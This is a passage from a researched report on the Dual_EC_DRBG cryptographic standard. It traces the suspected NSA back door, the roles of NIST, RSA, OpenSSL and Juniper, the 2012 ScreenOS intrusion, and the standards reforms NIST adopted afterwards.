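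NIST had an interest in blaming misplaced trust for its approval of a probable back door. Preneel found NIST's explanations plausible and called the agency negligent, but said there was too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. He also could not rule out that the NSA had put pressure on NIST's staff or managers. A 1989 agreement between the two agencies gave the NSA a possible means of doing so. Under the agreement, a joint working group reviewed NIST's security techniques before publication. Either agency could take an unresolved dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto, though he did not claim the NSA had used it over Dual_EC_DRBG. The agencies replaced the agreement in 2010.

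Felten concluded that NIST had honestly believed there was no back door, and the documents from 2004 support him. A conspirator would probably not have confessed incompetence or asked a puzzled question about Q, as Kelsey did long before anyone was investigating.

NIST also told the panel that it had asked itself, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" (meaning a back door), when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. To answer the first question, NIST had to judge the honesty of a partner it had worked with for decades, on evidence that only the partner had. NIST could have answered the second by 2005 from the mathematics alone, and then removed Dual_EC_DRBG without accusing anyone.

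### The NSA's account and the critics' account

Richard George, the former NSA official who said that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, also said in his May 2014 talk that he had told the standard's authors the NSA's parameters had to stay in so that the agency could use them. He said he had added that "you can let anybody else put any parameters in that they want". This matches Kelsey's record of the NSA's reply to the 2005 warning, so the explanation predates the Snowden disclosures. George did not mention the rule that denied validation to anyone who used other parameters.

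Bernstein and colleagues think that the NSA was attacking the whole system by which programmers get their random numbers. They say it designed a generator with a back door, had the generator's security exaggerated, and steered it into three organisations' standards. Their account explains several things that George's does not. If the NSA had only wanted certificates for its own equipment, it would have needed NIST's approval, and an ISO standard would not have helped. It would also have had no obvious reason to resist fixing the generator's bias, unless changing devices already in use was too much trouble.

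The critics' account could be true even if some of the steps weren't deliberate. The Americans may have sent X9.82, of which Dual_EC_DRBG was only one part, to ISO because they wanted a single consistent text. The validation rule may have been routine. Johnson's email is much harder to explain innocently, because a publicly generated Q would have protected every new user while the NSA's existing devices kept using the old one. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on why it had told Johnson to keep quiet.

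## How did an optional algorithm become a default?

SP 800-90 offered four random number generators and did not require anyone to use Dual_EC_DRBG, the slowest of them. Some vendors included it because an important customer wanted it. Others were already paying for validation and implemented all four. Several well-known vendors left it switched off, but RSA Security made it the default in BSAFE, an encryption library it licensed to other companies. Programmers who had never heard of the generator could therefore end up using it.

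### RSA's contract with the NSA

RSA says it made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in 2004, two years before NIST published SP 800-90. The company was an unlikely partner for the NSA because in the 1990s it had led a public campaign against the Clipper Chip, a component that would have let officials with a warrant get past the encryption in phones and computers.

Money may explain the change. In the Reuters investigation *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) cited two people familiar with a contract under which RSA received $10 million and made Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred or default method in BSAFE. According to the longer version of the story in the Lincoln Daily News, RSA had revenue of $310 million in 2005, of which the division that sold BSAFE and other developer tools brought in only $27.5 million. The payment was about 3% of the company's annual revenue and 36%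 of the division's.

Former employees told Reuters that business leaders rather than technologists had handled the deal, so nobody raised an alarm. Many of RSA's top engineers had left by then, and one veteran of its research laboratory said the group that used to shape BSAFE was basically gone. Several people also said government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as a secure advance.

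The contract may have come after RSA chose the default. Reuters reported that the payment was more than a third of the division's revenue in the previous year. That matches the 2005 figure, which would put the contract in 2006, about two years after RSA says it made the choice. If both dates are right, the contract didn't prompt the original choice, though it would have given RSA a strong reason to keep it.

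RSA's early adoption may also have helped the generator win NIST's approval. One official familiar with the proceedings told Reuters that the NSA had successfully argued for approval by citing early use of the generator "inside the government." The claim rests on one unnamed source, but it fits Kelsey's account of a committee that wanted existing products to comply. Kelsey didn't name the vendor that had already used the original constants. If that vendor was RSA, the endorsements were circular, because the NSA could cite RSA's product when seeking NIST's approval and RSA could later cite that approval when customers asked about the product.

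### What RSA denied

RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to use a generator that it knew was flawed, and said it had never entered into a contract with the intention of weakening its products. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published RSA's statement with an analysis that called it a "quasi-denial". RSA's main claim was that it hadn't known about the flaw when it signed, which the analysis described as probably true. But RSA did not deny that it had taken $10 million or that the contract had specified the default. It said only that it never disclosed details of its dealings with customers.

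RSA's statement is less convincing about the years after August 2007, when Shumow and Ferguson showed how a back door could work. RSA said it had kept the generator "as an option" because NIST had approved it and it was useful for FIPS compliance, and that it had relied on NIST to judge the new concerns. Princeton CITP pointed out that this explains why RSA kept the generator in the library, but not why it remained the default, since NIST had never recommended a default. RSA could have switched to one of the other three generators and left Dual_EC_DRBG available on request, although changing a validated module would have meant having a laboratory test it again.

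In February 2014 RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, tried to explain the default. Checkoway and colleagues quote him as saying that RSA increasingly sold its encryption tools only to the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default "allowed us to meet government certification requirements". Any of the four generators would have met those requirements. NIST also did not add SP 800-90 to its list of approved generators until January 2007, so certification can't have been the original reason unless RSA was planning well ahead.

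Coviello's explanation makes more sense if some federal customers wanted this generator in particular, and there is some evidence that they did. Schneier told the Globe and Mail, for *The strange connection between the NSA* (2014), that government contractors "were demanding it" while researchers were telling people not to use it. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks also says it added the generator because a customer asked.

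RSA's work with the NSA may have extended beyond Dual_EC_DRBG. Checkoway and colleagues found that the Java version of BSAFE contained disabled code for the TLS extension that an NSA employee had co-written. Since the extension never became a standard, RSA had little obvious commercial reason to implement it.

### Validation as a second route

Most vendors that included Dual_EC_DRBG did so without any known payment from the NSA. OpenSSL, the free library, is the best documented of them because its project manager, Steve Marquess, explained the decision in a public bug report. According to OpenSSL, a validation was expensive and took about a year on average, and the project had to wait years between validations, so it tried to fit as much as possible into each one. Dozens of sponsors paid for the work and listed the features they wanted. One asked for "all of SP800-90A", which meant all four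 generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

Marquess knew that Dual_EC_DRBG had a dubious reputation, but he included it because it was part of an official standard and OpenSSL was meant to be comprehensive. He didn't make it the default, and turning it on took a deliberately complicated series of settings. OpenSSL asked its testing laboratory whether it could use other constants and learned that it had to use the NSA's.

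Microsoft and Cisco also had products on NIST's list, but both made other generators the default, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). Dual_EC_DRBG often came packaged with the other three generators. Cisco said it had acquired Dual_EC_DRBG in third-party software and that none of its products used it.

### What the certificates count

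NIST published a list of validated implementations of its random number generators. In the cr.yp.to blog post *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014), Bernstein counted 73 certificates for Dual_EC_DRBG between July 2008 and March 2014, a period ending six months after NIST advised users to stop using it. Bernstein and colleagues describe the same list as covering dozens of commercial libraries. There can be more certificates than separate pieces of software. For example, other companies rebranded OpenSSL's module and had it validated under their own names, so the same code could pass many times.

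Neither figure measures how many people used the generator. NIST (2014) pointed out that most modules on the list contained more than one generator and that some used another by default. For those products, the number of certificates overstates the use of Dual_EC_DRBG. For BSAFE, the number could easily understate its use, since RSA validated its library and then licensed it to many other companies, whose customers don't appear on the list.

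Checkoway and colleagues also tried to measure how widely Dual_EC_DRBG was used by contacting web servers across the internet, and about 21.8 million replied. The researchers could often recognise Microsoft's library from the replies, but they couldn't tell whether a server's owner had turned on the generator. They couldn't reliably detect the C version of BSAFE, which was the easiest to attack. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many connections relied on Dual_EC_DRBG.

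### A validated generator that could not run

OpenSSL's version of Dual_EC_DRBG passed NIST's algorithm tests several hundred times, counting later validations and different computer platforms. It never worked in ordinary use.

The fault was in a safety check. A validated generator had to compare each block of output with the previous one, in case it got stuck repeating itself. OpenSSL generated a first block to use only for comparison, but the code then failed to update the generator's internal state. The check therefore reported that the generator was stuck, and the library stopped.

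The laboratory's tests missed this bug because they ran the software in a test mode that skipped the step containing it. That step threw away the first block of output, which would have put every later answer out of place when the tests compared the output with a list of correct answers. Marquess concluded that FIPS 140-2 testing "isn't very useful" for catching real-world problems. NIST's survey of the flaws that laboratories caught in early products suggests that this is too harsh, but a product can clearly get the arithmetic right and still fail.

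Marquess took the bug as proof that nobody had used Dual_EC_DRBG in OpenSSL. The fix took one line of code, but any change to the module voided its validation, so a federal customer who needed a certificate couldn't have used the fixed version until it was validated again. Other users had little reason to want this generator. Marquess is therefore probably right, which means a sponsor paid for the generator but apparently never used it.

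### The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper sold NetScreen firewalls, which ran an operating system called ScreenOS. The firewalls also created virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt an organisation's traffic as it crosses the internet. Their users included the Pentagon, major banks and nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies. In October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, Juniper released a version of ScreenOS that used Dual_EC_DRBG.

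Juniper's design appeared to have two safeguards. It replaced the NSA's constant Q with one of its own, and it used Dual_EC_DRBG only to seed an older generator, X9.31, whose output should have hidden what an eavesdropper needed. Juniper cited both safeguards in October 2013 to reassure customers.

Neither safeguard was sound. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) traced the history through dozens of released versions of ScreenOS and found that a programming error stopped X9.31 from ever running in the normal configuration, so the devices output numbers straight from Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper has also never explained how it generated its Q. If someone kept the secret number behind Q, they could have decrypted VPN traffic from 2008 onwards.

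In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and changed its constant Q. The intruder presumably knew the secret number for the new Q and could use it to read customers' traffic. This took very few changes because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Juniper "had already paved the road". The intruder also altered the stored answer that the software used to check its own generator, so the check still passed. Customers could not have found the change by testing the output, which looked as random as before.

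Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years. On 17 December 2015 it announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" that could allow an attacker to decrypt VPN connections. The first fix only restored Juniper's earlier Q. Juniper agreed to remove Dual_EC_DRBG only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

ScreenOS had a FIPS certificate throughout this design's early years despite the flaw, because the certificate covered X9.31 and the laboratory did not notice that X9.31 never ran. Dual_EC_DRBG, the generator that did run, could not have qualified with Juniper's own Q, because the validation rule allowed only the NSA's. Customers also could not have learned from a certificate for an earlier version that someone had altered the code in 2012. Checkoway and colleagues urged NIST to make its laboratories audit random number code more thoroughly.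 Such an audit might have exposed the programming error, but it would not have detected changes an intruder made afterward.

### Who asked Juniper to add it?

Juniper first gave a reason for using Dual_EC_DRBG privately. In 2016 it told a security researcher that the algorithm had been a "customer requirement", according to a Reuters report quoted in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (Schneier, 2020).

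In June 2020, sixteen members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden, asked Juniper for a fuller account. Juniper Networks (2020) replied that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had probably carried out the intrusion, and that the company relied heavily on NIST's standards in designing products. It added that Dual_EC_DRBG had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. In CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, Green said this was technically true, since the hackers had not used the generator to break into Juniper, but that it obscured what they did once inside.

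Juniper also told the lawmakers that it had added the generator at a customer's request, but it would not name the customer or say whether the customer was a government agency. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

The lawmakers then questioned the NSA. *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, lists their questions, including whether the agency had asked Juniper to use Dual_EC_DRBG with constants different from NIST's. They also asked for a "lessons learned" report on the generator. NSA officials had mentioned the report to Wyden's staff in 2018, but the agency said it could no longer find it.

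Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2021, gives the most detailed answer. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that the Department of Defense had made Dual_EC_DRBG a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew that experts suspected a back door, and some were concerned, but the company used the generator anyway because NIST had approved it and the customer was large. According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, was responsible for the 2012 change.

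Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's role is credible because four people supported it and it matches what Juniper had already admitted about a customer. But Bloomberg did not name its sources, and the Pentagon declined to discuss its dealings with the company. The case against APT 5 rests on Juniper's own inquiry. When CyberScoop reported on the matter in early 2021, the US government had not published an assessment of who was responsible or what the attackers had read.

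It is also still unclear why Juniper used its own Q. Richard George said the NSA needed the original constants for its own use, but that doesn't explain why the Pentagon, if it was the customer, would have accepted different ones.

### Payment, compliance, inertia and customers who never looked

Compliance was the most common reason for products to include Dual_EC_DRBG, but mostly as an unused option. It doesn't explain why RSA made the algorithm BSAFE's default, because a vendor could get a certificate with any of the four generators. Nor does it explain why Juniper used it in ScreenOS, which was certified with a different generator. A powerful customer seems to have brought about both decisions, by paying RSA directly and by offering Juniper future contracts. NIST's approval still mattered, because both companies could cite it to their critics.

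Inertia explains why the generator stayed in products after the warnings became public. RSA kept it as the default for six years and changed course only when NIST did, in September 2013. Juniper kept using Dual_EC_DRBG even then. Marquess had a better reason for not making changes, because even fixing a severe vulnerability would have required costly retesting.

The last cause is that hardly anyone checked. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical software firm, had licensed BSAFE in 2008 instead of writing its own code. Its engineers would have got their random numbers from Dual_EC_DRBG unless they had chosen another generator. RSA stressed that customers were free to choose another. But as Princeton CITP observed, companies pay a security firm largely for its judgment on such choices. Larkfield's own customers would not have been able to choose the generator at all.

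Cryptographers didn't check which products used Dual_EC_DRBG either. Those who knew it was dangerous assumed that nobody would use it, so they had little reason to look. Bernstein and colleagues recall that cryptographers considered the generator dead by the end of 2007, and that their biggest surprise of 2013 was how many products contained it. RSA had not exactly kept its default a secret, Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*.

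## Why did Dual_EC_DRBG stay approved after 2007?

NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG on its approved list because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number linking P and Q, and almost no one except the holder could have provided any. The mathematical case against the generator was essentially complete by August 2007, when Shumow and Ferguson gave their talk. NIST changed its advice six years later, four days after newspapers reported on the leaked NSA memos.

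### NIST's reply to Schneier

The talk reached a wider audience on 15 November 2007, when Wired published Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* Schneier wrote that the secret number might be held by the NSA, an NSA employee acting alone, someone at NIST or on the ANSI committee, or nobody. But NIST could not prove that nobody had it, and he advised readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". He recommended two of the other generators in SP 800-90 and wrote that NIST and the NSA had "some explaining to do".

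Barker, the co-author of SP 800-90, answered in a letter dated 28 November. In the version that Bernstein and colleagues quote, NIST had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers and was therefore "not withdrawing the algorithm at this time". In another version, probably a draft, NIST said only that it had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm". In the 2014 report of the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, Felten quoted one version and Preneel the other.

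Preneel called the reply evasive. He thought NIST should have found out who generated P and Q and told the public. Disclosure would presumably have led to immediate demands for withdrawal. Finding out would have taken little work, since the NSA had told the X9 committee in 2005 that it had generated the points.

The letter is also hard to reconcile with NIST's files. Johnson's 2004 email to Kelsey implied that the secret number had existed when someone made Q. It didn't show that anyone had kept the number, so Barker's statement was defensible if read literally. Barker may never have seen the email, but Schneier would have learned far more from it than from the letter.

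### Who had to prove what

The letter left critics to prove that someone held a secret number. They had no practical way to calculate it themselves, so realistically they needed a leak.

With the phrase "or will ever have", Barker also claimed more than NIST could know, because secrets get stolen. Bernstein pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog that the key to the back door was just a 78-digit number, and that half a million contractors held Top Secret clearances in 2013. Snowden was one of those contractors. Schneier had raised a more remote danger, that someone might solve the elliptic curve problem for this one pair of points and break every copy of the generator at once. NIST was relying on the NSA both to be honest and to keep a secret for as long as anyone used the generator.

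Bernstein described NIST's approach to standards as "innocent-until-proven-guilty". Courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction does grave harm, but wrongly removing Dual_EC_DRBG would have done very little, since users had three faster generators to choose from. Wrongly keeping it could expose everyone who used it, so the burden of proof should have fallen on those who wanted to keep it. Felten went further and thought that accepting the NSA's curve points would have been a mistake even if NIST had somehow known there was no back door, because the mere appearance of one discouraged people from adopting the standard.

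NIST had some reason to be cautious. If a standards body withdrew every method that someone cast doubt on, a competitor or a hostile government could get good methods withdrawn by spreading rumours. NIST also recommends fifteen elliptic curves that the NSA generated, and some people suspect those too. In theory, the NSA could have tried starting values until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Felten recommended that NIST generate new curves in public but thought it should probably let people keep using the old ones.

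But nobody has found such a weakness in the curves, while Shumow and Ferguson had shown how a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG would work. Two computers also need to use the same curve to communicate, but not the same random number generator. NIST could therefore have withdrawn Dual_EC_DRBG without committing itself to withdrawing everything the NSA had designed.

### The 2012 edition

NIST had a good opportunity to reconsider when it revised SP 800-90. It took public comments on a draft in 2011 and published the new edition, SP 800-90A, on 23 January 2012, almost four and a half years after the talk. NIST (2012) kept all four generators and the NSA's P and Q.

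The editors did revise the text about Dual_EC_DRBG. An appendix lists 27 sets of changes dated August 2008, a year after the talk. Several concern how software selects a curve for the generator. Another added an instruction, in the paragraph that introduces P and Q, to generate any alternative points by the approved method. Someone at NIST therefore edited that paragraph after the public warning but kept its requirement that products needing FIPS 140 certification use the NSA's points.

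In 2012, NIST's comparison of the four generators gave engineers little reason to worry about Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST wrote that it was the only one whose security was related to a hard problem in number theory, but didn't mention that whoever chose its elliptic curve points could have found a way around that problem. NIST also called it "a natural choice" for applications that already supported elliptic curves.

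According to Preneel, X9's working group discussed the 2007 talk and decided not to revise its own standard or withdraw the generator from it.

### Why critics did not press harder

Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use a generator as slow as Dual_EC_DRBG, so they had little reason to campaign for its removal.

Cryptographers also had plenty of other work. Preneel suspected that NIST's many publications had caused some fatigue among researchers, who lacked the time to follow them all. Bernstein notes that 200 cryptographers spent years choosing SHA-3, a new standard hash function, and lists eleven other cryptographic documents that NIST published over the same period. A cryptographer who had already dismissed Dual_EC_DRBG could easily find something more useful to review.

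Customers couldn't complain because they couldn't see which generator their products used. On 16 October 2013, five weeks after NIST advised against the generator, Cisco (2013) announced that an internal investigation had confirmed that none of its products used it. If Cisco had to investigate to find this out, its customers had little chance of finding out themselves.

### What removal would have cost

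The only reason NIST gave Schneier for keeping Dual_EC_DRBG approved was a lack of evidence. It may also have kept the generator for the same two reasons it had published it unchanged, which were that the Defense Department already used it and that NIST believed a back door was unlikely. Removing the generator would also have meant that products could no longer rely on it for validation.

The Defense Department's use of the generator was a weak reason to keep it approved. NIST has no authority over national security systems, so the department could have kept using the generator in them whatever NIST recommended. NIST could have made an exception for the department's other equipment. Lipner accepted that the need to validate existing devices might have been a sufficient reason to include the generator, but he saw no sign that NIST had questioned how important that validation was.

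If NIST had withdrawn Dual_EC_DRBG when Barker wrote to Schneier, probably few vendors, if any, would have lost a certificate, though RSA would have had to change the default in BSAFE. Bernstein's count of 73 certificates starts in July 2008, eight months after the letter. By 2014 more than 50 validated modules contained the generator, so most of the validated products that a withdrawal would have affected were added while NIST waited.

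The disruption was manageable even when NIST finally decided to remove Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST planned no transition period, because the other three generators were available and most of the affected modules already contained at least one of them. A firm like the hypothetical Larkfield would have been the worst affected if its software contained only Dual_EC_DRBG, because it would have had to add another generator and go back to the laboratory.

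NIST had been slow to withdraw a weak standard before. Preneel writes that the key length of DES, the encryption standard of the 1970s, was obviously inadequate in the 1980s, yet NIST withdrew its support only in 2004. He recommends regular reviews of every standard and an emergency procedure for withdrawal. Without them, a standard stays in force until someone chooses to remove it, and nobody at NIST was required to remove Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007.

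### The withdrawal

| Date | Event | Time since the public warning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Shumow and Ferguson describe the possible back door | – |
| 28 November 2007 | NIST declines to withdraw the generator | 3 months |
| 23 January 2012 | NIST keeps it in SP 800-90A | 4 years 5 months |
| 9 September 2013 | NIST advises people to stop using it | 6 years |
| 21 April 2014 | NIST removes it from the draft of the next edition | 6 years 8 months |
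| 24 June 2015 | NIST publishes that edition without it | 7 years 10 months |

In a bulletin, Lennon's *NIST Opens Draft Special Publication 800-90A* (2013), NIST "strongly" recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG until the agency had resolved the security concerns, and reopened SP 800-90A for public comment. RSA passed the advice on to BSAFE customers within two weeks. According to Converge Digest's *RSA Issues Security Alert Following NSA Disclosure* (2013), RSA added that it did not design or enable back doors in its products.

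The generator stayed approved for 21 and a half months after NIST advised against using it. NIST kept issuing certificates for it until March 2014. During this time the Department of Agriculture could have bought Larkfield's software with a valid certificate for a generator that NIST was telling everyone to avoid.

In April 2014 NIST told vendors to switch to another generator without waiting for the final text. It also told federal agencies and other buyers to ask vendors whether their products relied on Dual_EC_DRBG. After another draft and round of comments that winter, Barker and Kelsey published the revised standard, which kept the other three generators.

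### What finally made NIST act

NIST has acknowledged that it acted because of the news reports. It wrote in the September 2013 bulletin that "recent community commentary" had called the default points into question. But cryptographers had been questioning those points since 2007, and only the leaked memos were new.

The memos were arguably the kind of evidence that NIST had told Schneier it lacked. Yet NIST said it was removing the generator because the public had no confidence in it, not because someone held the secret number. It considered generating new points, which might have dealt with the concern, but decided to remove the generator. By this standard NIST could have acted in 2007, since most cryptographers had already lost confidence by then.

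Many more people were worried in 2013 than before. Lipner describes concern among foreign governments and companies that used American products built to NIST's standards. NIST now had to protect the reputation of all its cryptography, which mattered more than keeping one slow generator.

NIST has said much less about its inaction after the early warnings than about its original mistake. In January 2014 Representative Alan Grayson asked how NIST had responded when experts first raised concerns. Preneel observed that NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, described in his reply what the agency did in September 2013.

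The clearest admission from the NSA's side is still Wertheimer's 2015 letter expressing regret. Heilman (2015), one of the cryptographers who replied to it, considered the letter as a whole wilfully misleading. But Wertheimer conceded the critics' main point, that the potential for a trapdoor was reason enough to drop the generator, even without proof that anyone had the key. The NSA had known of that potential since at least 2005, when it answered Ferguson's warning, so by Wertheimer's reasoning it should have dropped Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST published it.

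## What did NIST change afterwards, and has it worked?

NIST now discloses when the NSA has designed an algorithm, explains where the constants in a new standard came from, and publishes the comments it receives and its responses. It has also hired more cryptographers. These changes would probably have stopped Dual_EC_DRBG, because outsiders would have learned about the suspicious constants before NIST approved the algorithm. But the new rules still allow NIST to approve a method that could contain a back door, and no known attempt at sabotage has tested them.

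### What the advisory committee recommended

In July 2014, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology used its seven experts' reports to recommend that NIST develop standards openly, document the work carefully, and hold open competitions where appropriate. The committee said NIST should hire more technical staff so that it could assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". It also said NIST's senior managers should review the requirement to work with the NSA and ask for changes wherever it limited NIST's independence.

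Some of the experts wanted to go further. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, wrote that the two agencies should put all their communications about standards in writing and on the public record, as Kostyuk and Landau report. The committee did not recommend this itself, but it urged NIST to consider all the experts' proposals.

NIST replied in February 2015. It had put an extra $6 million into cryptography and related work, and it promised to revise its agreement with the NSA. It also proposed withdrawing six old standards, including the Escrowed Encryption Standard, the specification behind the Clipper Chip. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had received 320 comments on that standard in the 1990s, and only two supported it. NIST adopted the standard anyway and still had not withdrawn it some two decades later.

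### The rules of 2016

NIST published its new process in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977, after two drafts and two rounds of public comment. Several of its rules address what went wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG.

| What went wrong | Rule since 2016 | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST named its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements | NIST credits any agency that designs an algorithm | The law can keep the names of individual NSA staff secret |
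| NIST did not explain where P and Q came from | New specifications must describe the origin of their constants | Outsiders need not be able to check the description |
| NIST left both papers on the bias out of its published comments | NIST posts and answers every comment it receives in response to a request | Comments at other times have less protection |
| NIST took private assurances from the NSA | NIST acknowledges the NSA's comments at every stage | NIST need not publish minutes of their meetings |
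| NIST relied on text from a closed committee | NIST considers how open a committee is before adopting its work | NIST decides how open is open enough |

Some of NIST's promises are missing from the final text of NISTIR 7977. In 2015 NIST said it was setting up an appeals mechanism for complaints that it had broken its own procedures (though not that a standard was insecure), but the document doesn't include one. Kelsey said NIST planned to keep email addresses open for its documents, so that anyone who found a flaw between comment periods would know where to send it. In the final text, NIST encourages people to report weaknesses for as long as an algorithm is in use, but there is no rule about keeping addresses open.

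Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST now accepts submissions to proposed standards only in writing. That would be a valuable safeguard, but it isn't in NISTIR 7977, where NIST expects some of the NSA's comments to come up at monthly meetings between the two agencies' staff.

NIST tightened its record-keeping. Kelsey admitted that each author had managed documents in their own way, so old drafts, minutes and internal analyses were often hard to find. NIST must now publish its reasons for every substantive change to a draft.

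### Would these rules have stopped Dual_EC_DRBG?

Under the 2016 rules, NIST would have had to tell readers in 2005 that the NSA had designed the generator, and explain where P and Q came from. It could have met the second requirement by repeating the NSA's statement to the X9 committee that it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". But cryptographers who read that in a public draft would surely have asked why the NSA hadn't used a public procedure. NIST would have had to post their comments and answer them.

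The answer could still have been poor. When serious objections remain, NIST itself decides whether it has considered them fully, and it makes the final decision. In 2006, NIST's editors thought that neither the bias nor the possible back door was a good enough reason to remove the generator. Editors with the same view could follow every rule in NISTIR 7977 and still keep it, though they would have to defend that decision in public.

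Outsiders might also have less time to object than they had with the draft of SP 800-90, which was open for comment for 47 days. NIST still specifies its random number generators in Special Publications, and it must allow at least 90 days for comments on a new FIPS but only 30 on a Special Publication.

In an April 2014 post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein had asked for a much stricter rule. He wanted NIST to delay each standard until there was clear evidence of adequate public review, and to abandon it if the review did not produce a solid consensus that it was secure. He also suggested that NIST immediately publish everything it exchanged with the NSA, though he conceded that the NSA could still pay third parties to pass on messages. He was commenting on the first draft of the process, which Kelsey described as mostly principles, and saw nothing in it that would protect the process against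 sabotage. The final version is more specific but contains neither of his proposals.

His rule on consensus would have stopped Dual_EC_DRBG, since the papers on the bias had already shown that cryptographers did not agree it was secure. But the rule would also make it easier for a competitor to delay a good standard with self-interested objections.

Kelsey was nearly as doubtful as Bernstein about procedures. He told cryptographers in 2015 that the planned changes might help, "but mostly they're not enough". He thought a change of culture at NIST, a different relationship with the NSA and more independent expertise would help more. He also wanted NIST to recognise that well-funded attackers were targeting standards. He said standards bodies were used to companies manoeuvring over patents, but much less used to insiders trying to weaken a standard so they could exploit it. NISTIR 7977 also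 acknowledges that formal processes are "necessary but insufficient".

### Reviewing old standards

NIST also promised to review its standards regularly, which it had not been obliged to do with Dual_EC_DRBG. It set up a review board in January 2021, almost five years after making the promise. According to a message on the *NIST Lightweight Cryptography* mailing list, the board had more than 40 publications to cover, some over 20 years old.

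The board aims to review each publication every five years, or sooner if problems arise. According to NIST's *Background and Approach*, the board invites comments and NIST reviews the publication internally. The board then announces a proposal to keep, revise or withdraw it, summarises its analysis, and invites comments again before NIST decides.

A review on this schedule might not have removed Dual_EC_DRBG, since NIST kept it when revising SP 800-90 in 2012. NIST must now also summarise its analysis, which is a more useful change. In 2012 it could leave P and Q in place without mentioning the 2007 talk, and a published summary would have made that omission much easier to notice.

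Reviews still run late. In July 2025, NIST invited comments on a January 2015 guide to managing encryption keys, according to its *Crypto Publication Review Project*. NIST promised to update NISTIR 7977 every five years, but its web page *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, last updated in August 2025, lists no version after 2016.

A harder problem is that few people respond. When NIST proposed withdrawing three old publications in 2021, it received one set of comments on one of them and none on the other two. In January 2025 it proposed revising two of its guides to using block ciphers, and nobody commented. These proposals may have been too uncontroversial to need a response. But when nobody comments, NIST can't tell whether cryptographers have checked a document and found it sound or have never opened it. Many cryptographers ignored Dual_EC_DRBG after 2007 because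 they assumed that nobody used it, and an invitation to comment might not have changed their minds.

### The post-quantum competition

Open review works far better when many experts have a reason to take part. NIST's search for post-quantum cryptography is the best example since the reforms. A powerful enough quantum computer would break today's public-key encryption and digital signatures, so NIST asked cryptographers around the world to propose replacements that could withstand one and to attack one another's proposals. It received 82 submissions from 25 countries.

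One candidate, SIKE, lasted until 2022, when researchers broke it. That was about six years after NIST opened the competition and two years before it published the first three standards, in August 2024, according to *The NIST Standardization Process*, an online guide. If NIST had approved SIKE after a few weeks of public comment, companies could have been using it when the attack appeared. In March 2025, NIST also selected HQC, which relies on a different kind of mathematics, as a backup in case of an attack on the algorithms it had already chosen.

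The National Academies' *Computer Security Division* (2025), an outside assessment, called the programme a jewel in the crown of the NIST laboratory that runs it and praised the competition as open, transparent and fair.

This success is weaker evidence for the reforms than it seems, because NIST already knew how to run a good competition. It had chosen AES, the encryption standard that replaced DES, through an open contest several years before it approved Dual_EC_DRBG. Kostyuk and Landau call that contest a model of openness. Dual_EC_DRBG was instead developed by a small group of editors. NIST still has to develop some standards that way, because competitions take years and about half of its cryptography group has been working on post-quantum algorithms. Most of its other standards will get much less attention.

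As far as anyone knows, the flaw in SIKE was an honest mistake, and other cryptographers had every incentive to find it. But they might not find a weakness that a skilled intelligence agency had deliberately hidden.

### The NSA's next two ciphers

ISO faced a closer parallel to Dual_EC_DRBG when the NSA asked it to standardise two of the agency's ciphers, Simon and Speck. Kostyuk and Landau report that ISO eventually rejected them because the NSA kept refusing to explain the security reasoning behind their design. ISO did not require proof of a back door, whereas in 2007 NIST had kept Dual_EC_DRBG because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number.

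Only a little of the credit is due to NIST's reforms, since ISO made the decision. In 2015 Kelsey had mentioned Simon and Speck as examples of algorithms that NIST would encourage the NSA to take to conferences and standards organisations. NIST would not consider an NSA design for its own standards without public review. The NSA did take the two ciphers to ISO, and this time the members demanded reasons. They were probably suspicious more because they remembered Dual_EC_DRBG, which ISO had once standardised, than because of NIST's new rules.

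### Has NIST regained trust?

Kostyuk and Landau think NIST's changes have worked. They argue that NIST took responsibility for its mistake, fixed its process and drew on goodwill from earlier competitions. Preneel, who had criticised NIST severely in 2014, told them in 2019 that NIST was "doing a good job". Kostyuk and Landau describe Bernstein, who still suspected a back channel between NIST and the NSA, as largely an outlier.

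Their main evidence is that leading cryptographers came back to work with NIST. Many attended a 2015 NIST workshop on post-quantum cryptography, and many later submitted algorithms. But cryptographers had good reasons to take part whether or not they trusted NIST. One senior cryptographer from Asia told Kostyuk and Landau that if NIST chose an algorithm, people would use it all over the world. A researcher who distrusted NIST might also be especially keen to examine what it was about to approve.

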